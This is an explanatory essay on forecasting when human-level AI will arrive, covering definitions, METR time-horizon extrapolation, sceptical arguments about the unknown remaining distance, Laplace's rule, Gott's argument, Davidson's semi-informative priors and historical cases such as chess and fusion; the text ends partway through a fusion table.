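# Trend extrapolation and the unknown remaining distance in forecasting human-level AI

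## What a date forecast for human-level AI has to know

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability. It is usually a probability distribution over dates, for instance a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one. Forecasters most often ask about human-level AI, meaning AI that can do people's intellectual work at least as well as they can. The date matters because human-level AI would affect paid work. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, quoted by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson in *The Turing Trap* (2022), wrote that real human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated."

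Researchers have predicted dates for human-level AI almost since the field began. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted it within twenty years, and *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, lists similar predictions from the decades since. Forecasters now survey experts, run prediction markets and compare computers with the brain. Much of this work relies on trend extrapolation, in which the forecaster measures how something changed in the past and assumes that the pattern will continue. Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 study of timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, a US funder, cites a review of old technology forecasts in which trend analysis typically did better than expert judgement. But a trend shows only how fast AI is progressing, and a date also depends on how far it still has to go.

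### Versions of the target

Forecasters mean different things by human-level AI. The survey questions with the most answers come from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." They also asked about full automation of labour, the point when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. For both, they told respondents to ignore work that requires being human, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

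The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. Occupations are more or less bundles of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap.

HLMI also has an older meaning that is easier to satisfy. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in a 2014 survey, used it for a machine that can practise most professions at least as well as a typical person. This definition doesn't require every profession, a typical person is a modest standard, and there is no limit on cost. Muehlhauser tried to make this version exact. The machine would have to match the median worker in 95% of the occupations that the US government lists, after at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times what the human costs. Those numbers are choices, and Muehlhauser pointed out that someone worried about jobs might prefer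 70% of occupations, a year of training and the same cost as a human. Someone worried about losing control of AI might pick a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and require the machine to match the 90th-percentile worker at any price. Published forecasts rarely give this much detail, so it is often unclear whether two of them concern the same event.

The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined even more loosely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, collects the definitions in use. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work" but doesn't specify which work that is. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead required the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten domains of cognition, including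 reasoning, memory and perception. A stricter standard, "top human-expert dominating AI", covers systems that match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Some forecasters don't compare AI with people at all and predict transformative AI, which they define by its effects, such as economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

These targets can't be ranked simply from easy to hard. OpenAI's version and the Müller and Bostrom version are clearly easier than HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it, because a machine can meet them while failing at a large minority of jobs. Beating the best experts at cognitive work is harder than matching a typical worker, but it requires no physical work. Full automation of labour includes the jobs of truck drivers and surgeons, both of which Grace and colleagues named in the questions leading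 up to it. The last few per cent of any list can also take by far the most effort. Muehlhauser expected that by the time a machine reached human level at its final occupation, it would be vastly superhuman at many of the others.

A forecast date can also shift by decades depending on whether it refers to the first existence of a capability, its deployment in ordinary products, or measurable change in society, which Sarma and colleagues treat as separate. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing after factories began adopting it. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no large effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Even Sarma and colleagues blur the distinction when they describe full automation of labour as requiring deployment, which the survey's wording expressly rules out.

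### Measure, pace and endpoint

Suppose a forecaster has settled on one of these targets and wants a date for it by extrapolation. The forecaster then needs a measure that tracks progress towards the target, a pace, meaning how fast the measure is rising, and an endpoint, meaning the value of the measure at which the AI would count as human-level. The gap between the present value and the endpoint is the remaining distance. The arithmetic is that of any journey:

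time to arrival = remaining distance ÷ pace

A car with 300 kilometres to go, travelling at a steady 100 kilometres an hour, will arrive in three hours. A passenger who can read the speedometer but doesn't know the destination can't predict the arrival time, however accurate the speedometer is. And if the road doesn't lead to the destination, the distance already covered doesn't help predict it either. Many measures of AI grow by repeated doubling, so it is natural to measure their remaining distance in doublings. The time left is then the number of doublings still to come multiplied by the time each one takes.

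The best-known recent measure of ability is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI system succeeds half the time (or at some other stated rate). METR has tracked time horizons over several years of models, which gives forecasters a rate of progress but not an endpoint. One forecaster might take a horizon of a month's work as human-level and another a whole career, and the trend line doesn't show which is right.

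The time horizon also may not track progress toward human-level AI. METR calculated its main figures mostly from software and research tasks. METR (2026) reported fairly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. One model's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson argued that the phrase "human-level AI" wrongly suggests that intelligence "falls on a single dimension". If abilities are this uneven, there may be no single distance to human-level AI to measure.

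### The sceptical argument

The case against dating human-level AI from a trend has four steps.

1. A date needs an endpoint as well as a pace.
2. Nobody knows all the abilities that human-level AI requires.
3. An ability that nobody has identified has no place on any measure.
4. So a trend, taken alone, gives no date.

The idea is nearly as old as AI research. In the autumn of 1958, the logician Yehoshua Bar Hillel toured the American laboratories working on machine translation. The field had grown from about three full-time researchers in 1952 to more than two hundred, and early results had convinced many of them that a working system was close. In *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States*, Bar Hillel (1959) called this an illusion. He argued that researchers had quickly solved many problems, but that these were "just the simplest ones" and the few that remained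 were very hard. One group at Georgetown University still hoped for fully automatic, high-quality translation within about five years. Bar Hillel offered to find printed Russian sentences that its program, or any other program in the near future, would fail to translate correctly.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a name he credited to Bar Hillel. In the passage that Mitchell quotes, Dreyfus describes it as the belief that AI researchers had been "inching along a continuum" towards AI since their first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counted as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Dreyfus later wrote in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) that first-step thinking "has the idea of a successful last step built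 in."

Both men went beyond the four steps. Dreyfus held that there was no reason to think AI was getting closer, or even that it was possible. Bar Hillel attached to his report what he considered a proof that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. But by 2021 Mitchell was listing translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines. If the remaining distance is unknown, it may be short or long, so a sceptic who says the goal is remote is also making a forecast.

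Mitchell restated the fallacy for the era of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, which lies behind most recent AI. In her version, the mistake is to assume that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. Commentators hailed the chess computer Deep Blue as a first step towards an AI revolution, IBM described its Watson system in similar terms, and the language model GPT-3 was also called a first step. Mitchell objected to inferring from a remarkable narrow result how far the whole field had advanced, and she named common sense as the obstacle that earlier optimists had kept running into.

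Her paper also gives the best reason to believe premise 2. People are mostly unaware of how their own minds work, and least aware of what they do best. In the 1980s, engineers built "expert systems" by asking specialists to write down the rules they followed. These systems failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists had also relied on background knowledge they hadn't thought to write down. A list of the abilities human-level AI needs could have similar gaps if people write it by reflecting on what they do.

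Definitions such as HLMI refer to what machines can do, not the underlying abilities, so a forecaster could use a list of occupations as the endpoint. The list would settle how to recognise human-level AI when it arrives, but not where it lies on the measure the forecaster is extrapolating. Forecasters plot computing power or test scores, and nobody plots a trend in "share of all occupations done better and more cheaply". Someone still has to say what amount of computing power or what test score corresponds to machines doing every occupation on the list to that standard.

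Erdil (2025) supports premise 3. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, he argues that extrapolation works tolerably for tasks that AI can already do a little and badly for tasks it cannot do at all. His example is a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016 of what AI could and could not then do. The table omits answering questions, generating images, programming and mathematics, the abilities that stood out nine years later, so anyone extending the trends of 2016 would have extended the wrong ones.

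But the same history can count against the sceptic. According to Erdil, those abilities came from larger scale and better algorithms, even though nobody had charted them. So an ability that a measure doesn't track may still appear as the measure rises. Probably the most important disagreement between people who trust the trends and people who don't is whether this will hold for whatever is still missing. Erdil concludes that forecasters who extrapolate from present abilities will tend to underestimate what is coming.

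### Three replies

Some forecasters accept that the endpoint is unknown but argue that it can still be bounded. The human brain exists, so whatever it uses must be enough. Erdil lists the ingredients: as much computation as a brain performs, as much experience as a person has while growing up, and a learning algorithm that is small enough to fit in the genome and that evolution found with a finite amount of search. Erdil thinks that, for most tasks, developers already have everything except the algorithm. This argument sets an upper limit, but a loose one, because Erdil's ceiling for the computation in evolution's search is fifteen to nineteen powers of ten above what developers had already used.

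A forecaster can also set an earliest date for human-level AI by listing what current systems lack and estimating the least time needed to develop it all. The gaps that premise 2 warns of don't undermine this limit, since an ability missing from the list could only push the date later. The time estimates are the weak part. Muehlhauser, who used this method to rule out HLMI within ten years of 2016, admitted never having seen anyone base such a limit on much more than gut feeling.

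Another reply is that when growth is fast, misjudging the remaining distance changes the forecast date only a little. The 2026 forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons grow about tenfold a year, and at that pace misjudging the endpoint by a factor of ten shifts the date by only about a year. The post also expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, which would make the same error shift the date by more. A deeper limitation is that the reply applies only to an endpoint that lies on the measure, while the sceptic claims in premise 3 that the measure leaves out some of what matters.

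The last reply is that people have to act whether or not they have a date, and their actions assume one. A ministry that makes no preparations for human-level AI in the 2030s is acting as though it will come later. Sarma and colleagues describe the large technology firms' investments, more than $300 billion a year at the time, as "an implicit forecast", but note that a firm may also spend heavily just to avoid falling behind a rival. Leaving the assumed date unstated makes it hard to check, though this doesn't show that a trend can supply the date. A sceptic can reasonably answer that plans need a range of possibilities more than they need a date, and Sarma and colleagues recommend much the same to governments.

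Premise 1 is arithmetic, so evidence bears mainly on premises 2 and 3. The sceptic's case is stronger if the list of missing abilities has kept growing as systems improved, while the case for extending the trends is stronger if abilities that nobody was measuring have regularly appeared as computing power and test scores rose. Each reply also depends on a separate question: whether the limits on the endpoint are narrow enough to be useful, whether growth stays fast for long enough to make up for the errors, and whether the dates people have written down have been any better than their unstated ones.

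## How uncertainty about the distance changes the date

A forecaster who knows the pace but has only a rough idea of the endpoint can still work out how wrong the date might be, which depends mainly on how the measure of progress grows. If the measure rises by the same amount every year, doubling the remaining distance doubles the wait, but if it doubles at regular intervals, an endpoint twice as high adds only one more doubling period to the wait.

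### Exponential and linear growth

Let P be the present value of the measure, E the endpoint and D the doubling time. After n doublings the measure stands at P × 2ⁿ. It reaches the endpoint when P × 2ⁿ = E, so the number of doublings still to come is log₂(E ÷ P), and

time to arrival = D × log₂(E ÷ P)

Time horizons can illustrate this. In May 2026 METR warned that its tests could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so this example uses 16 hours as the present value (P). Suppose three forecasters choose endpoints (E) of a work-month (167 hours), a work-year (2,000 hours) and ten work-years (20,000 hours). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates the recent doubling time at 3.6 months. METR's older estimate was 7 months, according to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year*. The last column of the table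 shows the time needed if the horizon instead gained a fixed 16 hours every year, which is (E − P) ÷ 16 years.

| Endpoint | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Gaining 16 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months | 9 years |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 25 months | 49 months | 124 years |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 37 months | 72 months | 1,249 years |

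The forecasters' dates differ by more than a thousand years if growth is linear, but if it is exponential they differ by two years at the faster pace and four at the slower one. Under exponential growth, each tenfold change in the endpoint adds or removes 3.3 doublings, regardless of the forecaster's starting point.

An error in the present value shifts the date in the same way. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that the newest models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Starting from 40 hours instead of 16 would bring every date in the table forward by about five months at the faster pace, or nine at the slower. The measurements can also be very imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimated horizon of 12 hours for one model released in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval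 from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is a twelvefold range, but at 3.6 months per doubling it amounts to only 13 months of progress.

The pace matters more than the endpoint because the doubling time multiplies the number of doublings remaining. For the ten-work-year endpoint, a doubling time of 7 months instead of 3.6 adds 35 months. At the faster pace, the endpoint would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 800 to shift the date as much. The fitted pace seems fairly stable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. This stability supports the estimate of the past pace, but it can't show that the pace will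 continue.

Whether growth is exponential depends partly on the units. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares time horizons, which curve steeply upwards, with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score and has risen more nearly in a straight line. Lewis argues that these are essentially the same picture on different vertical scales, and that equal steps on either scale are not equal gains in ability. If each extra hour of time horizon meant the same gain in ability, Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) would have been a bigger advance over Opus 4.5 (about five hours) than Opus 4.5 was over having no AI.

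Redrawing the scale changes how large the uncertainty looks, but not the date at which a given curve reaches a given point. A tenfold error looks enormous in hours and modest in doublings, and only the doublings matter for the date. So when growth is fast, an uncertainty of a few doublings changes the date only a little. But if the endpoint could lie anywhere within a factor of a billion, the uncertainty is 30 doublings, and the possible dates span nine years at the faster pace and seventeen at the slower.

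### If growth speeds up or levels off

The table assumes that every doubling takes equally long. If the next one takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, the three endpoints are about 11, 19 and 24 months away, so the choice between them matters even less. This assumption would have to fail at some point, because it implies that the horizon passes every finite endpoint within 36 months, which no real process can do. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the endpoints are 14, 34 and 60 months away, and mistaking a work-year for ten work-years shifts the date by 26 months instead of 12.

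Growth could also follow a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. With a ceiling of 3,000 hours, the horizon would reach a work-year after 31 months instead of 25, and it would never reach ten work-years because that is above the ceiling. A ceiling far above the endpoint would hardly change the date.

The data so far don't show where a ceiling might be. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. It had seen no sign of a slowdown that would justify fitting a logistic curve. But the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so, as METR points out, tiny differences in the data would produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. A forecaster should therefore expect a smooth exponential record whether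 the ceiling is very high or merely some way off.

### When several abilities are required

All of these calculations put the endpoint on a single measure. If human-level AI requires several abilities, it arrives only when the last of them does:

date of human-level AI = the latest of the dates for the required abilities

Suppose a job requires two abilities. The first is completing self-contained software tasks, where the time horizon is 16 hours and doubles every 3.6 months. The second is handling the messier work inside a real organisation. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that, at an 80% success rate, benchmark-based estimates of the time horizon were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as that inside Google. Naam also found slower growth on real work. Suppose, then, that the second horizon is half an hour,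 roughly a thirty-third of the first, and doubles every 7 months.

If the job requires a horizon of a work-year in both abilities, the first reaches it in 25 months. The second needs 12 doublings, which take 84 months, so AI can do the job in seven years. Doubling the pace of the first ability wouldn't bring that date forward. If the second horizon doubled only once a year, the wait would be twelve years. If nobody had measured the second ability, the forecaster would see a clean trend, calculate 25 months and have no way of knowing that the answer was wrong.

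Some abilities can be measured but don't yet show a trend. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. If every model scores zero, a forecaster can't use the scores to calculate a doubling time or to tell whether the first useful design will come with the next model or many years later.

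The same argument applies to probabilities. Suppose that each of two abilities has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. If their arrivals are independent, the chance of having both is 25%, and with ten such abilities the chance of having them all is about 0.1%. If they always arrive together, the chance stays at 50% however many there are. The chance of having every ability by a given date therefore depends heavily on whether different abilities improve for the same reasons.

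There is some evidence that different abilities improve together. Lewis notes that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people's scores on different mental tests are correlated. Erdil's history of abilities that appeared without anyone charting them also suggests that scale and better algorithms are a common cause. But the correlations come from abilities that people have been able to test, and the sceptic is worried about the others. Even when abilities are strongly correlated, one can trail another by years, as the second horizon does in the example.

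HLMI covers every task, so its date depends on the last necessary ability to arrive. A trend in one necessary ability therefore gives an earliest date for HLMI, assuming that the trend and its endpoint are right, but it can't give a latest date. A machine could meet one of the looser definitions without having every ability, though it would probably still need judgement on open-ended problems.

### Spreading the endpoint over a range

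Some forecasters spread their probability over a range of endpoints instead of choosing one. They often use a log-uniform prior, which means that before seeing the evidence in question, they give every doubling within the range the same probability. If the range runs from a to b, the chance that the endpoint lies below x is log(x ÷ a) ÷ log(b ÷ a).

The range of time horizons from 16 to 20,000 hours contains 10.3 doublings. If the horizon required for human-level AI is equally likely to fall in any of them, each doubling has a probability of just under 10%, and the required horizon is as likely to be below 566 hours as above it. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon grows from 16 to 566 hours in about a year and a half. Because the horizon doubles at a steady rate, human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in each month until the horizon reaches 20,000 hours.

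The usual reason for choosing a log-uniform prior is that the forecaster may not know even the order of magnitude. A uniform distribution between 16 and 20,000 hours would put 90% of the probability above 2,000 hours, because most of the range lies there. A log-uniform prior avoids this and gives the same answer whether the forecaster counts in hours or years.

But the forecaster has to set limits on the prior, because without them the total probability is infinite. The upper limit in particular can decide the result. If the range extends to two million hours, or a thousand work-years, the chance of reaching the endpoint within 37 months drops from 100% to 61%, although nothing about AI has changed. Erdil takes the limit from biology, in a log-uniform estimate of the computing power needed to discover human-level algorithms. To get a date from the prior, the forecaster also has to supply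 a pace, though not necessarily a trend in ability.

### Laplace's rule

Some other methods need neither a measured pace of progress nor an endpoint. Their main evidence is that researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and have not yet succeeded.

The oldest of these methods is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats each day, or in this case each year, as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and it begins by regarding every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1 ÷ (n + 2). The chance of failing in all of the next m trials is then

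(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. Subtracting from 1 gives

chance of success within m years = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

After 70 years without success, the chance of success within the next 10 years is 10 ÷ 81, or about 12%. The chance of success within the next 71 years is 50%.

One objection is that the choice of a year as the trial is arbitrary. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for a decade without an earthquake. One counts the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of a quake in the next decade at 33%. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 48%. To avoid this, Sevilla and Erdil make the trials shorter and shorter until the answer stops changing. The chance of no success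 in the next t years, after T years without one, is then 1 ÷ (1 + t/T). For AI, the length of the trial makes little difference after 70 years of failure, since this formula gives a 12.5% chance of success in the next decade, compared with 11% using decades as trials and 12% using years.

The starting assumption, a uniform prior, is harder to defend. It treats every chance of success as equally likely at first, which averages to 50%, so the rule would have given AI researchers an even chance of succeeding in their first year. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, calculates that it would have given them a 91% chance within ten years. Nobody should have believed that about an ambitious research project, and a forecast that starts so high is still too high after the failures have lowered it. The forum post *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects to the uniform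 prior because it makes a chance between 0 and 0.0001 no more plausible than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes rarely succeed and there is little reason to expect a chance in the second range. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that their version is also too aggressive when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

### Gott's argument from elapsed time

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived almost the same formula from a different argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Copernicus denied that the Earth has a special place in the universe, and Gott assumed that an observer has no special place in time. If so, the present is equally likely to fall anywhere between the start and the end of whatever the observer is looking at. There is a 50% chance that the present falls in the first half, which would mean that at least as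 much time remains as has already passed. More generally, the chance that the future will be at least Y times as long as the past is 1 ÷ (1 + Y). With 95% confidence, the future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past.

For a search that has lasted 70 years, the 95% range for the time remaining runs from about 1.8 to 2,730 years. If the search can end only in success, it has a 12.5% chance of succeeding within ten years, the same figure that Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives.

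In *Space Longevity*, Gott defended the method by testing it on the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993. The 95% formula was right about how much longer they would serve in 94.55% of cases, with one case undecided.

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks a test of this kind misses the point. In a large group of dogs of all ages, about half are in the first half of their lives, so Gott's rule is true of the group. It doesn't follow that a dog known to be twelve has a 50% chance of reaching 24. A forecaster who knows the dog's age should start from what they already believed about dogs' lifespans and rule out those shorter than twelve years. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), Caves says he listed the 24 dogs belonging to people in his department, picked the six older than ten and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each that it would not live to twice its age, with odds of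 two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, but by 2008 all six dogs had died and Caves would have won every bet.

Caves objects to Gott's rule in some cases but not all. The rule follows from one particular prior, in which the probability of a total duration falls with the square of that duration. This prior suits cases where nobody can identify any relevant time scale. Dogs and buildings, however, have typical lifespans, and the rule ignores what people already know about them. It therefore predicts too long a future for old dogs and too short a one for new buildings. Davidson gives the example of someone who expects a month-old building to stand for about one month more.

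The search for human-level AI is a less clear case, since no search of quite the same kind has finished. But the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grow at measurable rates, so the search has some time scales. Caves adds that, for most things, watching how they develop improves a prediction more than refining the prior does. This favours looking at the trends, despite their problems.

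People also disagree about who counts as a typical observer. A commenter on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that late in the search, many more people wonder when AI will arrive than did early on. If their number grows exponentially, the median observer lives just one doubling time before human-level AI arrives, which makes it look close. The argument gives a short wait if the typical observer is someone interested in AI forecasts and a much longer one if it is someone in a randomly chosen year since 1956, but it provides no basis for choosing between them.

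### Semi-informative priors

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson tries to keep the useful part of Laplace's rule and replace its starting assumption with evidence. He asks what someone should believe if they went into isolation in 1956 and have since learned only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI has not arrived. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

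The most important input is the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1 in N, then after n failed years, with Davidson's usual setting for how fast failures lower the estimate,

chance of success within m years = m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2. Davidson prefers N = 300, within a range from 100 to 1,000. At the end of 2020, N = 300 gave a 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, and the full range gave 1.5% to 9%. After six more years without AGI, the same formula gives 2.6% for the remaining ten years.

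Davidson chose the range by comparing AI with several reference classes, meaning groups of similar cases whose record might carry over:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. Davidson lists eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years. Allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out, this suggests about 1 in 300, or 1 in 50 on an optimistic reading.
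- Technologies that transformed work and society. If there have been only two, the yearly chance of another should be below 1 in 130.
- Transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020. A high chance for each would imply an implausible number of breakthroughs every decade, so the chance should be below 1 in 100.
- Famous mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians have resolved them at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year.

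The choice of reference class is the weakest part of the method, as Davidson concedes. He calls all of these arguments "fairly weak" and accepts that a reasonable person could differ from the figures by a factor of three or more. The conjectures have the best data but are the least like AGI, and the classes most like it have few cases or poor data. The defence is that several weak comparisons are better than Laplace's 50%, which isn't based on any comparison.

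The start date matters fairly little if each year is weighted by its technological progress, since a year in the Bronze Age brought far less progress than a year today. Counting all years equally from 5000 BC, on the argument that people were already trying to automate their work then, would add thousands of failures and cut Davidson's 4% to 0.2%. With his weighting, the whole period before 1956 counts as a few hundred trials at most, and the estimate is about 3%. Moving the start to 2000, when brain-level computing power first became affordable, raises it only to 5%. When the first-year chance is low, failure is likely anyway, so adding or removing failures changes the estimate little. For the same reason, 70 years of failure are weak evidence that AGI is still far away, and lower a yearly chance of 1 in 300 only to 1 in 370.

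The definition of a trial matters more. If each 1% increase in the total years that researchers have worked on AI counts as a trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%, because the field has grown faster than most. If the trial is a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system, the chance is 15%. Davidson combined all three definitions, gave 10% weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

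One commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a forum summary of the model, called the model useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success could be known or could bear on later trials. Davidson answers that the trials are a way to express a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take, and that nobody needs to believe in them literally. A forecaster can set the distribution by asking how likely success was within, say, the first 50 or 100 years.

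Davidson also tested what happens if AGI requires several independent abilities. With the chance of success in the first century held fixed, the forecast rose, rather than falling as one would expect, from 4.2% for one ability to 5.4% for two and 6.9% for a hundred. Requiring many abilities makes early success unlikely, which moves probability from the first decades to later ones, including the present. The model also contains no information about how many abilities are still missing, so there may be only one. Showing that several independent abilities were still missing would justify a lower figure, but that requires evidence about the remaining distance, which Davidson deliberately left out.

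A prior that leaves out the remaining distance can make the probability of AGI too high or too low. Davidson thought the near-term probabilities were too high because the AI of 2021 was so far from AGI, and found that ruling out success before the end of 2025 cut the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. The model also omits anything AI has learned to do since 2021, which can make its probabilities too low. Davidson recommends extrapolating the rate of progress instead when people can tell what fraction of a project is complete. Someone who accepts the time horizon as a measure of that fraction should therefore give this kind of prior little weight, while someone who thinks the time horizon leaves out a required ability has more reason to keep the prior.

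## Trend forecasts for earlier technologies

People have extrapolated trends in many technologies other than AI, and many of the outcomes are now known. The largest studies cover prices, which are easy to measure and have plenty of data. Predictions of a first success, such as the first computer to beat the world chess champion or the first fusion power plant, have to be judged one at a time, and their accuracy varies much more.

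### Statistical tests on costs

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, beer and solar power. They fitted each formula to the data available by some past year and compared its predictions with later costs.

Two simple formulas forecast costs well. Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aircraft, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. A generalised version of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, but the two gave similar forecasts because production also tended to grow exponentially. The follow-up study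 *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law predicts too much progress, the other usually does too, and by a similar amount. A more complicated formula that combined the two fitted the past well but predicted so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of their final comparison.

The errors grew with the length of the forecast. On a logarithmic scale, the square root of the error rose by about 2.5% a year. A forecast for electricity from home solar panels, based on data ending in 2009, had an expected error of a factor of two for 2020 and about five for 2030.

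Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a random walk with drift:

log of this year's cost = log of last year's cost + drift + random shock

The drift is the average pace. In this model the cost doesn't return to an old trend line after a bad year, so the shocks accumulate. Starting with 66 technologies, Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement and made 6,391 forecasts for the other 53. The forecasts looked up to 20 years ahead, and each used only the five most recent yearly changes. The squared error grew roughly in proportion to

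τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from the accumulated shocks and the second from misjudging the drift. With m = 5, the typical error on the logarithmic scale is five times as large ten years ahead as one year ahead, and nine times as large after twenty. The real errors were larger than this basic model implies, because good and bad years tended to come in runs, but they grew with time in much the same way.

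The price of solar panels had been falling by about 10% a year, and Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of data to estimate a chance of about 5% that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. In their model, one standard deviation in the 2030 price equals about ten years of progress at the usual pace. So even with a clear measure and a known target price, a forecast 17 years ahead could easily miss by a decade. A steeper trend would not have been more reliable over the same period, because technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, roughly in proportion.

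Extrapolation still compares well with expert opinion in some fields. Farmer and Lafond cite expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. But both studies predicted the unit cost of things people already knew how to make, not when a technology would gain an ability it lacked.

### Computer chess

Of all abilities, chess skill has the data most like price data. Players have numerical ratings, and a program that plays rated opponents gets a rating on the same scale. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) that a computer would beat the world champion before the end of the century. He later explained that programs had been gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best human rating barely moved, and that at this rate programs would overtake the best human in 1998. IBM's Deep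 Blue lost a match to the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997.

Kurzweil knew both how fast chess computers were improving and the rating they had to reach. If he had misjudged the champion's rating by 100 points, his predicted date would have moved by only about two years. Knowing the endpoint didn't help much without a trend. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrongly predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

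The forecast succeeded because its target was only chess. Many early researchers had assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to play well, but *The AI Progress Paradox*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, points out that chess programs succeeded by methods that had very little to do with general intelligence. Anyone who had used a champion's rating as the endpoint for human-level AI would have predicted the match almost perfectly but been wrong about when human-level AI would arrive.

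### Fusion power

In nuclear fusion, light atoms join and release energy. The main measure of progress is the triple product, which multiplies the density of the hot fuel by its temperature and by how long it holds its heat. Physics determines the triple product that a power plant needs, and Wurzel (2019), in *Measuring Progress in Fusion Energy*, puts it at about 5 × 10²¹ keV seconds per cubic metre.

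Most of the progress came from tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold the fuel in a magnetic field. The triple products in the table come from *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025), and the doubling times are calculated from them.

| Year | Tokamak | Triple product | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | |
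| 1984 | Alcator C | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 years |
| 1995 | TFTR | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 4 years |
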